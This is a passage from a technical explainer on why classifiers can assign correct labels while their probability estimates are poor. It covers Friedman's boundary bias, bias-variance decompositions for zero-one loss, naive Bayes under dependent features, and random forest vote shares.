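| 3,200 | 0.092 | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| 12,800 | 0.078 | 10.5% | 1.6% |

Without a correction, the error rate falls about as slowly as the squared error. More smoothing no longer helps, and the best K for labels is between 5 and 9, even smaller than the best K for squared error. Friedman then subtracted 1/4 from every estimate before comparing it with 1/2, which is the same as raising the decision threshold to 3/4. This correction moves the base rate onto the threshold and makes the boundary bias negative everywhere. The best K for labels rises to 4,400 at the largest sample size, and the error rate drops to 1.6%.

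The shift makes the probabilities less accurate. The average estimate was close to the average true probability before the shift, so subtracting 1/4 from every estimate adds about 1/16 to the average squared error. Some of the shifted numbers are also negative, so they cannot be probabilities.

Shifting every estimate so that the base rate lands on the threshold works here because every true probability is 0 or 1. It can overcorrect when some true probabilities lie between the base rate and 1/2. In the spam example, it adds 0.12 to every estimate, which raises the one-link messages from 0.382 to 0.502 and wrongly labels them spam. Adding 0.108 instead gives 0.46, 0.49 and 0.54, and every label is right again. Under the smoothing formula, the correct shift is α × (1/2 − ȳ), but the user doesn't know α, the amount of smoothing.

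Errors in the estimates can also produce wrong labels when the classes are equally common, as they were in another of Friedman's simulations. There, the positive class filled only a quarter of the space and was therefore denser near the boundary. With 12,800 training cases, the error rate was 9.6% without a shift and 1.8% with the best shift, which was only −0.05. A shift of −1/4 did worse than none. The best shift also changed with the number of inputs and the amount of data, so Friedman advised choosing it together with K by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held out from training.

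### Can better probabilities give worse labels?

Friedman wrote that more accurate probability estimates "often can make [classification] worse". The worked example and the shift both show that this can happen. Of the two learners with means of 0.6 and 0.9, the one with more accurate probabilities classifies worse, and subtracting 1/4 makes the probabilities worse but the labels much better.

But the plug-in bound limits the excess error to twice the square root of the average squared error in the probabilities. With a squared error of 0.09, the bound allows an excess error of up to 0.6, which is easily enough for a reversal. With a squared error of 0.0001, the excess error is at most 0.02. So better probabilities can go with clearly worse labels only while the probabilities are still fairly inaccurate, as they usually are when there are many inputs.

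It is less certain how often this happens on real data. Friedman's simulations used very simple boundaries, and he warned that they might not represent real problems. He cited two earlier studies of real data, one of them on consumer credit, that had understated the method's performance by using small values of K. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos ran a broader test on 30 public data sets, training on 100 resampled versions of each. Error was lowest at K = 1 on 13 data sets and at K = 21, the largest value he tried, on 11. On average, raising K from 1 to 21 increased the bias component of the error by 4.9 percentage points and reduced the variance component by only 0.8.

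Domingos concluded that this contradicts Friedman's suggestion that very large values of K should help, and proposed that the boundary bias becomes positive for most cases as K grows. The test is incomplete, because Friedman's best K was 57 even with only 100 training cases. Still, the results are evidence against recommending heavy smoothing in general. Smoothing improves labels when it leaves most mean estimates on the right side of the threshold, and it apparently doesn't do that on many real data sets.

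### Bias and variance defined on the labels

Friedman described errors in labels through the bias and variance of the probabilities. Other researchers wanted a bias and a variance for the labels themselves, which would add up to the error rate as they do for squared error. Kohavi and Wolpert proposed one such formula in 1996. Let P be the share of training sets for which the classifier predicts the positive class. Then

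error rate = (η − P)² + P(1 − P) + η(1 − η)

They called the three terms squared bias, variance and irreducible error. The sum is correct, but the way it is divided is odd. If η is 0.9, the Bayes rule always predicts the positive class, so P is 1 and the formula gives the rule a squared bias of 0.01. Domingos objected that the best possible classifier should have no bias.

Domingos's own definitions start from the main prediction, the label that the learner chooses most often over training sets. The bias B of a case is 0 if this is the best label and 1 if it is not. The variance V is the share of training sets that lead to a different label. Zero bias in this sense is the same as being order-correct, Breiman's term for a learner that predicts the true top class more often than any other. With two classes,

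error rate = (2p − 1) × N + B ± V

where p is the share of training sets that lead to the best label and N is the Bayes error for the case. The sign before V is plus when B is 0 and minus when B is 1. For the steady learner with a mean of 0.6, this gives 0.954 × 0.1 + 0 + 0.023, or about 0.118, which is the Bayes error of 0.1 plus the excess error of 0.018. For the steady learner with a mean of 0.4, B is 1 and the error rate is 0.882. As in Friedman's analysis, variance hurts when the usual label is right and helps when it is wrong.

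Domingos also covered more than two classes, which Friedman had left for future work. When the usual label is wrong, changing it helps only if the new label is the best class. With two classes it always is, but with ten it may be another wrong class. Variance should therefore reduce accuracy more as the number of classes grows, other things being equal.

The awkward signs and multipliers in these formulas are unavoidable. In *Bias-variance decompositions*, Heskes (2025) calls a decomposition clean if noise, bias and variance add up to the expected loss, the noise doesn't depend on the predictions and the variance doesn't depend on the true labels. He proves that squared error, up to a change of variables, is the only symmetric loss with a clean decomposition. His theorem assumes a continuous loss, but a small example is enough to show the problem for zero-one loss. Suppose a learner predicts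 the positive class for 60% of training sets, so its main prediction is positive and its variance is 0.4. If the true label is positive, the bias is 0 and the expected loss is 0.4, which equals bias plus variance. If the true label is negative, the bias is 1, so bias plus variance is 1.4, but the expected loss is 0.6. Taking the negative class as the central prediction fails in the same way when the true label is positive.

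Domingos defines variance differently from Kohavi and Wolpert, but Nikolaou shows that with two classes, both variances increase as two copies of the learner, trained on separate data, disagree more often about a case. Developers can measure this disagreement without true labels.

In one of his experiments, the label depended on one feature, 16 yes-or-no features were irrelevant, and the Bayes error was 15%. He compared learners that all fitted 4,096 noisy training labels almost perfectly. A learner that used the label of the nearest training case had an excess error of 0.125, and two copies of it disagreed on 30% of new cases. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an excess error of 0.005, and two copies disagreed on 1.4%. Low disagreement does not rule out positive boundary bias, though, because two copies can agree on the wrong label.

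### Learning the sign without the size

In Friedman's analysis, labels can be good while probabilities are poor because the labels depend on the distance from the mean estimate to the threshold, divided by the estimate's standard deviation. Later researchers found the same structure in linear models with more features than training cases. In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) cite an older textbook's remark that "classification is easier than regression function estimation" and show that the gap between the two tasks can be as wide as possible.

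In their model, a real number z is a weighted sum of the features, and the label is the sign of z. The threshold is therefore 0 instead of 1/2. Many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The researchers compare how well it predicts z with how well it predicts the sign, when z depends on one feature and has a variance of 1. Two quantities determine both errors. Survival, S, is the fraction of the true feature's weight that the learner recovers. Contamination, C, is the standard deviation of what the irrelevant features add to the prediction. When S is positive,

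squared error = (1 − S)² + C²

label error = (1/π) × arctan(C/S)

A small squared error requires S close to 1 and C close to 0, but a small label error only requires C to be small compared with S. If S is 0.1 and C is 0.01, the squared error is 0.81, not much better than always predicting zero, but only 3.2% of the labels are wrong. If S is 1 and C is 0.5, the squared error is only 0.25, but 14.8% of the labels are wrong. Muthukumar and colleagues compare the ratio of S to C to Friedman's ratio. Their formula is exact because they assume that the features are normally distributed.

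They then ask what happens as the training set grows and the number of features grows faster. A few favoured features, including the true one, have larger variance than the rest, and a higher exponent q makes this advantage smaller. With 529 training cases, for example, there are 12,167 features, of which 23 are favoured. At this rate of growth, the outcome depends on q as follows.

| Value of q | Squared error for z | Error rate for labels |
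|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.75 | rises to 1, as bad as always predicting zero | falls to 0 |
| Between 0.75 and 1 | rises to 1 | rises to 1/2, as bad as guessing |

In the middle range, survival shrinks towards zero, so the predicted numbers become useless. The predicted sign is still right because contamination spreads thinly over the many irrelevant features and shrinks even faster. Unlike the models in the textbook's examples of good labels without good numbers, the model here can represent the true function, and the gap comes from learning with limited data.

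LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) prove in *Task Shift* that, in the same kind of linear model, a model trained only on labels cannot predict the numbers unless the true signal has one particular size. Multiplying every z by ten leaves every label unchanged, so the labels carry no information about the scale.

The classifier's weights are still useful because they tend to be largest for the features that matter. If z depends on only t features, LaBonte and colleagues use the t largest weights to identify them, then fit new weights for those features on a small number m of examples with known values of z. The squared error is proportional to t/m, and if the values of z contain no noise, t examples are enough to recover the true weights exactly. The method assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that their variances are not too unequal. In their simulations, it also worked where fitting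 the values of z directly with the smallest possible weights failed.

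## Naive Bayes: right labels from evidence counted twice

Naive Bayes is the best-known example of a classifier whose labels are much better than its probabilities. It treats each feature as separate evidence, so when two features carry the same information, it counts that information twice. Simple examples show exactly how much this distorts the probabilities and when it changes the label.

### How naive Bayes combines evidence

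By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a class for a given case is proportional to the class's base rate multiplied by the probability of seeing the case's features in that class. The second factor is hard to estimate, because most combinations of features are rare or missing in the training data. Naive Bayes replaces it with one factor for each feature:

score for class c = P(c) × P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c) × … × P(x_a | c)

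Here P(x₁ | c) is the proportion of cases in class c that have this value of the first feature, which developers can estimate by counting. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Dividing each class's score by the sum of all the scores gives its estimated probability.

The product is correct if the features are independent within each class, meaning that once we know the class, knowing one feature doesn't help us predict another. This is rarely true. Frank, Trigg and colleagues (1999), in *Naive Bayes for Regression*, give the example of predicting a fish's species from its length and weight. Even among fish of one species, the longer ones weigh more.

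A spam filter looks for particular words in a population where half of all messages are spam. The word "free" appears in 70% of spam and 30% of ordinary mail, "meeting" appears in 10% of spam and 40% of ordinary mail, and the two words are independent within each class. A message with both words scores 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.035 for spam and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06 for ordinary mail. The probability of spam is 0.035/0.095, or 0.37, so the filter labels the message ordinary. Because the words are independent within each class, both the probability and the label are correct.

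### Counting the same word more than once

Suppose the developer adds a feature that always agrees with the one for "free", such as a second column that records the same word. It adds no new information, but naive Bayes multiplies the scores by 0.7 and 0.3 again. The table shows the estimated probability of spam as the number of copies grows, first for a filter that uses only "free" and then for one that also uses "meeting".

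| Times the filter counts "free" | Message with "free", filter uses only that word | Message with "free" and "meeting", filter uses both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.999 |

In the middle column, the odds of spam are 7/3 with one copy and (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, with ten. The filter's probability of spam rises almost to 1, though the evidence justifies only 0.7. Its label doesn't change, just as squaring the odds changed no labels in the earlier example.

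In the right-hand column, the label changes as soon as the filter counts "free" twice, because that doubles the weight of the evidence for spam but not of the evidence against it. The base rate is also evidence that the filter counts only once. If 20% of messages were spam and the filter used only "free", its estimates would be the same as those in the right-hand column.

Domingos and Pazzani worked out the general case, with equally common classes, a feature A, an exact copy of A, and a feature C that is independent of A. Let p be the probability of the positive class given A alone, and q the probability given C alone. The best rule and naive Bayes choose the positive class under different conditions:

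best rule: q > 1 − p

naive Bayes: q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For "free" and "meeting", p is 0.7 and q is 0.2. The best rule chooses spam only when q is above 0.3, but naive Bayes chooses it whenever q is above 0.155, so naive Bayes wrongly chooses spam here. The two rules disagree only when q falls between these two limits, which would happen in 9.7% of cases if every combination of p and q were equally common. However, naive Bayes gives the correct odds only when A is uninformative or completely decisive.

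Some of the mistakes in this narrow region are serious. When A favours the positive class, a mislabelled case's true probability of being positive can be anywhere between 1 − p and 1/2. At p = 0.7 it is at least 0.3, so the chosen label is at most 0.4 more likely to be wrong than the other label. But if p is 0.99 and q is 0.001, the true probability is 0.09 and naive Bayes gives 0.91. Extra copies of A also widen the region. With very many copies, the label in effect depends on A alone, and it is wrong for a quarter of all combinations of p and q.

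### Optimal in half of the space

Domingos and Pazzani call a classifier locally optimal for a case when its expected zero-one loss there is the lowest possible. For two classes, they describe each case by the true probability η of the positive class, the naive Bayes score r for that class and the score s for the other, so every possible case is a point in a cube. Their theorem shows that when η is above 1/2, the label is optimal if r ≥ s, and when η is below 1/2, it is optimal if r ≤ s. Each condition holds in half of its part of the cube, so naive Bayes is locally optimal in exactly half of the volume of possible values. Its probabilities are exact only on a single line through the cube. Domingos and Pazzani concluded that the classifier "has a much greater range of applicability than previously thought".

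The corollary is weaker than it sounds. A rule that calls every case positive is also optimal in half of the volume, the half where η is at least 1/2. A reversed naive Bayes, which always picks the class with the lower score, is optimal in half of the volume too. All three get the same result because the calculation treats η as unrelated to r and s. But a trained classifier's scores come from the same population as the true probabilities and usually rise and fall with them.

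The corollary shows that naive Bayes can choose the best label even when its features are not independent. According to Domingos and Pazzani, researchers before 1997 tacitly assumed that it could not. Whether it usually does depends on the concept it has to learn and on the data.

### What naive Bayes can and cannot learn

Domingos and Pazzani proved that naive Bayes labels every case correctly when the class is a conjunction, meaning that a case belongs to the class exactly when several yes-or-no features are all true. Their proof assumes the classifier trains on every possible combination of feature values, each equally common.

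In an example with two features, a quarter of the cases are positive, and both features are true in all of them. Each feature is true in a third of the negative cases. For a case with both features true, the positive score is 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/4, and the negative score is 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/12. Naive Bayes therefore gives the correct label with a probability of 0.75, but the true probability is 1 because no negative case has both features true. Every other case has at least one false feature, which no positive case has, so its positive score is zero and its label is also correct.

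The two features are dependent within the negative class, because if one is true the other must be false. This dependence makes the estimate worse as the conjunction gets longer. When all features are true, naive Bayes gives the positive class a probability of 0.64 with three features, 0.55 with five and 0.503 with ten. The true probability is 1 in each case, and the label is always right, but by a shrinking margin.

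The proved result can fail when the combinations are not equally common. Suppose both features are true in 10% of cases, only the first in 45% and only the second in 45%. For a case with both true, the positive score is 0.1 and the negative score is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, so naive Bayes mislabels every positive case. Domingos and Pazzani considered such failures artificial, because they require the concept to be true in fewer than one case in 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features. That limit is 25% of cases with two features but about 0.1% with ten, where mislabelling the positive cases hardly affects accuracy.

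The same result holds for disjunctions, which are true if at least one feature is true. *An Analysis of Data Characteristics that Affect Naive Bayes Performance* (Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar, 2001) extends the result to features with more than two values. If exactly one combination of values belongs to one class and all the others belong to the other class, naive Bayes labels every combination correctly.

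But when the features are categories, naive Bayes can only separate classes that a weighted sum can separate, because the logarithm of its score is a sum with one term for each feature. With ten yes-or-no features and two classes, it stores 21 proportions, while there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide the 1,024 possible cases between the classes. Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two features is true, is the standard example of a rule that no weighted sum can represent. Each feature is true in half of the cases of each class, so neither feature alone is evidence for either class, and the two scores are equal. In Domingos and Pazzani's test, with six irrelevant features and 128 training cases, naive Bayes was right 46.1% of the time. When they replaced the two relevant features with a single feature recording their combination, its accuracy rose to 100%.

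Naive Bayes also fails on some concepts that a weighted sum can separate. If a case is positive when at least 8 of its 25 features are true, naive Bayes also labels cases with 6 or 7 true features as positive. If at least 17 must be true, it labels cases with 17 or 18 as negative. For each concept, all the mistakes lie next to the boundary and go in the same direction, so Domingos and Pazzani could correct them by adding a constant to one class's score.

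### Dependences that cancel

Naive Bayes can also tolerate dependence when the dependence affects both classes in the same way. Write R₊ for the true probability of a combination of features in the positive class divided by the product that naive Bayes uses in its place, and R₋ for the same ratio in the negative class. Then

true odds = naive Bayes odds × R₊ / R₋

If the two ratios are equal, the errors cancel and even the probability is right. If they differ, the label is still right as long as the correction doesn't move the odds across 1. The ratios can be far from 1 in both classes, so strong dependence alone does no harm. Stephens (2018) credits Zhang with proposing that what matters is how dependence is distributed between the classes. Dependences among different groups of features can also offset one another if one group pushes the odds up and another pushes them down.

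Kuncheva (2006) proved an exact result of this kind in *On the optimality of Naïve Bayes with dependent binary features*. She was working on the diagnosis of BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, and had no data set, only experts' estimates of how often each sign appears in animals with and without the disease. Because nothing was known about how the signs occur together, she had to treat them as independent, and she wanted to know how much dependence the classifier could tolerate.

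Kuncheva proved that, for two yes-or-no features and two equally common classes, naive Bayes always chooses the best label if the features have the same covariance in both classes. The covariance within a class is the proportion of cases that have both features, minus the proportion expected if the features were independent. The true probability of each combination of features in a class is the naive Bayes product plus or minus this covariance. The same amount is added to or subtracted from both classes' scores, so the difference between them doesn't change.

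Suppose "prize" and "winner" each appear in 60% of spam, and they appear together in 46%. Each appears in 20% of ordinary mail, and they appear together in 14%. The covariance between the two words' appearances is 0.10 in each class.

| Words in the message | Share of spam | Share of ordinary mail | True probability of spam | Naive Bayes estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
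| Only "prize" | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Only "winner" | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The classifier chooses the right label in every case, even though its probability estimates are all wrong. They are too extreme when the two words agree and not extreme enough when they disagree.

The guarantee no longer holds if the classes are not equally common or if there are three features. Kuncheva measured how much this matters by generating 10,000 random sets of probabilities for each case.

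| Features and classes | Covariances | Problems with at least one wrong label | Average excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, random base rates | equal | about 13% | 0.0018 |
| Two features, random base rates | unrestricted | about 32% | 0.0135 |
| Three features, equal base rates | equal | about 57% | 0.0157 |
| Three features, equal base rates | unrestricted | about 92% | 0.0564 |

Equal covariances cut the average excess error by more than two thirds in both settings, but with three features most problems still had at least one wrong label.

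Naive Bayes does not generally find the correct boundary between two normally distributed classes with equal covariances, although Kuncheva remarks that it does. For example, suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in both classes, and the class means differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Naive Bayes ignores the second feature because its distribution is the same in both classes. The best rule uses it to remove some of the noise from the first feature. If the classes are equally common, the best rule has an error rate of 20% and naive Bayes has one of 31%. Equal dependence in the two classes therefore helps naive Bayes but does not guarantee the correct boundary.

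### Which dependences do harm

Dependence between features can be harmless, so its strength should be a poor guide to how well naive Bayes will do. Rish and colleagues tested this with simulated populations. They gave the classifier the exact proportions instead of estimates from a sample, so any excess error came from the independence assumption. They measured dependence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another within a class.

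They proved that naive Bayes is optimal when the classes are equally common and every feature is a one-to-one function of the first. Ten copies of the word "free" are features of this kind, even if each copy uses a different code. The dependence is then as strong as it can be. In their simulation, the second of two features was such a function of the first most of the time and random otherwise. Naive Bayes was optimal when the function always held and when the features were fully independent, and it did worst in between. The mutual information fell steadily from the first case to the second, so the error could not be predicted from it. Even at the worst point the loss was small, because the average error rates of naive Bayes and the best rule all lay between 33.6% and 34.8%.

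If one combination of feature values accounts for all but a small share δ of a class, the naive Bayes product is within nδ of the true probability of every combination, where n is the number of features. With two features and δ = 0.01, no probability is off by more than 0.02. Rish and colleagues found that the excess error shrank as the classes became more concentrated. In their noise-free problems, the entropy of a single feature within each class, which measures how spread out its values are, predicted the error better than mutual information did. The prediction was still rough, especially when the two classes were about equally common.

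Together with Domingos and Pazzani's example, these results show when counting evidence more than once does harm. If every feature repeats the same evidence, naive Bayes exaggerates the evidence but doesn't change its direction. If only some features repeat one another, the repeated evidence gets too much weight compared with the rest.

Developers trying to improve naive Bayes can make it less accurate by merging its two most dependent features into one. In an artificial problem with six features, Domingos and Pazzani found that this lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 90.1%. They also tried each possible merger and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out training cases. This procedure always merged the two least dependent features, and accuracy rose to 96.9%. On a real data set of chess endgames, held-out accuracy explained about 50% of the variation in how well different mergers did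 on new cases, while the strength of dependence explained 0.6%.

### Performance on real data

On 28 public data sets, Domingos and Pazzani compared naive Bayes with three leading learners of the time: C4.5, which builds decision trees; PEBLS, which compares each case with stored examples; and CN2, which learns rules. They split each data set at random 20 times, each time training on two thirds and testing on the rest.

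| Learner | Average accuracy | Data sets where naive Bayes did better / worse | Share of the accuracy gap explained by dependence (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 79.1% | | |
| C4.5 | 77.2% | 19 / 9 | 0.04 |
| PEBLS | 77.6% | 16 / 11 | 0.0004 |
| CN2 | 76.2% | 20 / 8 | 0.002 |

The last column shows that many of the data sets contained a lot of dependence between features. The average dependence between pairs of features barely predicted whether naive Bayes would beat its rivals. On a small data set about labour contracts, where the features were strongly dependent, naive Bayes had an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 78.1% for C4.5. On the chess endgames, which had some of the weakest dependence between pairs, naive Bayes reached only 88.0%, compared with 99.2% for C4.5.

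The measure covers only pairs of features, so it can miss a dependence that appears only among three or more. The advantage of two or three percentage points is also an average over mostly small data sets. It shows that naive Bayes was competitive with methods from the 1990s. The Bayes error of these data sets is unknown, so the result doesn't show whether naive Bayes's labels were close to the Bayes rule's.

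Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, reviewed the empirical evidence and the proposed explanations for why naive Bayes does so well. Kuncheva draws two explanations from their review and from Domingos and Pazzani. The first is that naive Bayes has fewer quantities to estimate than most rival methods, so it is less likely to overfit a small sample. The second is that developers often remove strongly correlated features before training, so the remaining features may be closer to independent than the original set.

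Domingos and Pazzani tested the effect of sample size on artificial problems with 16, 32 or 64 yes-or-no features, in which sets of rules determined the class without noise. They averaged the results over 100 problems for each setting. The problems suited C4.5, which would make no errors with unlimited data, while naive Bayes would still mislabel about 30 to 35% of cases. Yet naive Bayes was more accurate with training sets of up to about 1,000 cases, and C4.5 needed more training data to overtake it when there were more features.

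This fits Friedman's finding that variance can matter more than bias for labels. With 64 features, naive Bayes estimates 129 proportions, nearly all from about half of the training set. A decision tree splits the data repeatedly, so each prediction depends on a small group of cases that changes from sample to sample. Domingos and Pazzani cite an earlier comparison on real data by Kohavi, in which naive Bayes tended to do better with hundreds to thousands of cases and C4.5 with thousands to tens of thousands. So some of the success of naive Bayes in 1997 reflects the size of the data sets researchers were using.

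### When the prediction is a number

If naive Bayes classifies well because only the top class matters, it should do worse on tasks where the whole distribution matters. Frank and colleagues tested this by adapting it to predict numbers. Their version estimates a probability for every possible value of the target, still treating the features as independent given the target. It then predicts the mean of this distribution to minimise squared error, or the median to minimise absolute error.

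An error in the probabilities often leaves the most likely value unchanged but usually changes the mean. Suppose the values 1, 2 and 3 have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the values are equally common overall, counting all the evidence twice changes these probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most likely value is still 1, but the mean falls from 1.7 to 1.45.

When used to predict numbers, naive Bayes almost always did worse than two leading methods on 32 mostly real data sets. One of those methods fits a separate weighted linear regression around each new case, and the other builds a decision tree with a linear regression at each leaf. Dividing the target into ranges and using ordinary naive Bayes did about as badly.

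Frank and colleagues also built an artificial problem in which the features were independent once the target was known. On this problem, naive Bayes clearly beat the tree method and was slightly better than the weighted regression. In a further experiment, they found that the independence assumption caused its poor results on real data. Errors that leave a label unchanged therefore show up in numerical prediction.

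### Too smooth or too extreme?

Researchers have described the errors in naive Bayes probabilities in opposite ways. Friedman counted naive Bayes among the methods that over-smooth, giving estimates too close to the base rate. Bennett (2000) found in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* that its estimates for text documents approach 0 or 1 exponentially as the documents get longer. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* compared learning methods and also found that naive Bayes pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. According to the documentation for tidymodels, a set of statistical software packages, naive Bayes predictions with many features form a U-shaped distribution, mostly near 0 or 1.

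Friedman argued that naive Bayes spreads the probability within each class over more combinations of features than the true distribution does, and he inferred that its estimated class probabilities must be too smooth as well. The ten copies of "free" show where this inference fails. Only two combinations ever occur, all ten features present or all ten absent, and in spam they have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Naive Bayes spreads the probability over 1,024 combinations and gives "all present" only 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. So its distribution is much smoother than the true one, as Friedman said.

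But the class probability depends on the ratio of the two classes' probabilities of "all present". In ordinary mail, that probability falls from 0.3 to 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. Both classes' probabilities are far too small, but the one for ordinary mail has shrunk much more. The smoother distributions within the classes therefore raise the ratio from 2.3 to about 4,800, and the estimated probability of spam from 0.7 to 0.9998.

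Friedman's description does fit some problems. For the conjunction of ten features, naive Bayes gave a probability of 0.503 when the true probability was 1, and for exclusive-or its estimate stays at 1/2. In both problems, it misses the evidence that only the combination of features provides. When features overlap, it counts the shared evidence more than once. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the features overlap or provide additional evidence in combination, and a single classifier can make both errors, as the "prize" and "winner" filter did.

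In text, repeated evidence seems to be the main problem. Bennett's explanation is that adding words to a document does not always add information, but naive Bayes treats every word as new evidence. If each word multiplied the odds by 1.05 on average, the odds would be about 130 after 100 words and about 17,000 after 200. This growth would be right if the words were independent within each class. Bennett tried to correct the estimates with a family of functions that slow their growth.

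Small samples can also produce extreme estimates, even if the features are independent. If a word never appears in the spam used for training, its estimated proportion is zero, and multiplying by zero cancels all the other evidence for spam. Developers usually prevent this by adding a small amount to every count. With the correction that Domingos and Pazzani used, a word absent from all 50 spam messages in a training set of 100 gets a proportion of about 0.0002, which can still outweigh many words that favor spam.

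Friedman's explanation of the labels depends only on how often the estimates fall on the wrong side of 1/2, not on the direction of the error. If the classes are equally common, ten copies of a feature give the wrong label for exactly the same training sets as one copy, because the extra copies only raise the estimated odds to the tenth power, which keeps them on the same side of 1.

The direction of the error does matter when repairing the probabilities. Over-smoothed estimates have to move away from the base rate, while overconfident ones have to move towards the middle. A developer who treated Friedman's description as a general rule would push a text classifier's estimate of 0.99 even closer to 1.

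## Random forests: a majority vote is not a probability

Naive Bayes calculates a probability for each class, even if it is badly distorted, whereas a random forest in its original form only counts votes. It trains several hundred classifiers on altered copies of the same data, and each votes for a label. Users often read the share of votes for a label as its probability. But that share measures how often the training procedure produces a classifier that votes for the label, which can be far from how often the label is right.

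### From one tree to a forest

A random forest is made up of decision trees, which sort cases with a series of tests, such as whether a message has more than two links. The training algorithm picks each test to separate the classes as well as possible, and the final groups are called leaves. A new case gets the most common label among the training cases in its leaf.

Decision trees are unstable, because a small change in the data can alter an early test and then every test below it. Breiman (1996) exploited this in *Bagging Predictors*. Bagging draws many samples with replacement from the training data, each as large as the original, so each sample repeats some cases and leaves out about 37% of the original cases. It then trains one tree on each sample and chooses the label with the most votes.

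With 50 trees, bagging lowered the error rate on all seven data sets in Breiman's first test, by 6% to 43%. On one of them, an artificial problem with a known Bayes error of 14%, a single tree had an error rate of 29.1% and the bagged trees 19.3%, so voting removed about two thirds of the error above that minimum.

Breiman's random forest (2001) makes the trees differ more by considering only a few randomly chosen features at each split. Many software packages call the number of features considered mtry. The trees usually keep splitting until every leaf contains training cases of only one class. *To tune or not to tune the number of trees* (2017) gives the usual rule for two classes: the estimated probability is the share of trees that vote positive, and the label is positive if that share is above 0.5.

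### Why voting improves the labels

Breiman's argument uses two sets of probabilities for a case. P(j) is the true probability of class j, and Q(j) is the proportion of training sets for which the learner predicts class j. A single trained version is right when its label and the true class agree, which happens with probability

accuracy of one version = sum over classes of Q(j) × P(j)

In Breiman's example, the positive class has a true probability of 0.9, and the learner predicts it for 60% of training sets. A classifier trained on a single random training set is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, while the Bayes rule is right with probability 0.90.

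This learner's accuracy is only 0.58, but it is order-correct because it predicts the truly most likely class more often than any other. If many versions trained on separate training sets vote, the positive class wins and accuracy rises to 0.90.

The table shows how this happens as the number of trees grows, assuming that their votes are independent.

| Trees | Vote share for the positive class (mean ± standard deviation) | Chance that the majority is positive | Accuracy |
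|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.6 ± 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.6 ± 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 101 | 0.6 ± 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.6 ± 0.02 | 0.999996 | 0.90 |

On average, 300 of 500 trees vote for the positive class, with a standard deviation of about 11. The positive class fails to get a majority about four times in a million. The vote share is almost always between 0.55 and 0.65, while the true probability P is 0.9. Adding trees makes the label more reliable, but it brings the vote share closer to Q, which is 0.6, rather than to P. Given enough trees, the label would be the same whether Q were 0.55 or 0.99.

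### Trees that share their training data

Breiman's argument assumes a new training set for each version, but a developer has only one. Bagging imitates new training sets by resampling that one, so the trees in a forest share most of their data. If the training set contains misleading cases near the case to be labelled, many of the trees will make the same mistake.

Let ρ be the correlation between the votes of two trees in the same forest, measured over many training sets. The variance of the vote share is then

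Q(1 − Q) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/T)

where T is the number of trees. More trees shrink only the second part. In Breiman's example with ρ = 0.1, the vote share of 500 trees has a standard deviation of 0.156, and infinitely many trees would only reduce it to 0.155. If the vote shares roughly follow a bell curve, the majority is wrong for about 26% of training sets, and the accuracy is 0.69 instead of 0.90. If ρ is 1, all the trees agree and the accuracy is 0.58, the same as for one tree.

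This is why random forests restrict the features at each split. The restriction makes each tree weaker, but it lowers the correlation between them.

Bagging doesn't help a learner that barely changes when the data change. Breiman bagged the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training case, on six data sets, and the error rates stayed the same to one decimal place. The nearest training case appears in about 63% of the resampled data sets, so when there are many votes its label always wins, and it gets at least about 63% of them whatever the label's true probability.

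### What the vote share estimates

Sometimes the vote share is a good estimate of the true probability. A tree grown until its leaves are pure gives a new case the label of one or a few similar training cases. Suppose the new case and every training case that might share a leaf with it have a true probability of 0.7. The tree then votes positive about 70% of the time, so the vote share is close to the true probability.

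This fails if the training cases in the leaf have different true probabilities from the new case, because Q is then close to the average of the training cases' probabilities. It also fails if the leaves are large. A leaf in which 70% of the training cases are positive always gives a positive vote, so if every tree puts the new case in such a leaf, the vote share is 1.

Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, show how far a forest's estimates can be from the true probabilities without affecting the labels. They generated 1,000 training cases with 50 features, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The true probability of the positive class is 0.3 if the first feature is negative and 0.7 otherwise, so the Bayes error is 0.3. The other 49 features are irrelevant.

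One forest considered a single random feature at each split, and another considered 30. The first produced probabilities close to 0.5, while the second produced probabilities centred on the true values of 0.3 and 0.7. Both had an error rate of 0.3, the best possible.

Their explanation starts from which training cases contribute to a prediction. They define the proximity K(x, z) of two cases as the share of trees in which both fall into the same leaf. The forest's estimate is then approximately an average of the training labels, weighted by proximity:

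estimate for x ≈ sum of K(x, xᵢ) × yᵢ ÷ sum of K(x, xᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive training case and 0 for a negative one. Statisticians call this kernel regression, and K is the kernel. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) also treats forests as weighted averages of training labels, in order to measure how much smoothing they do.

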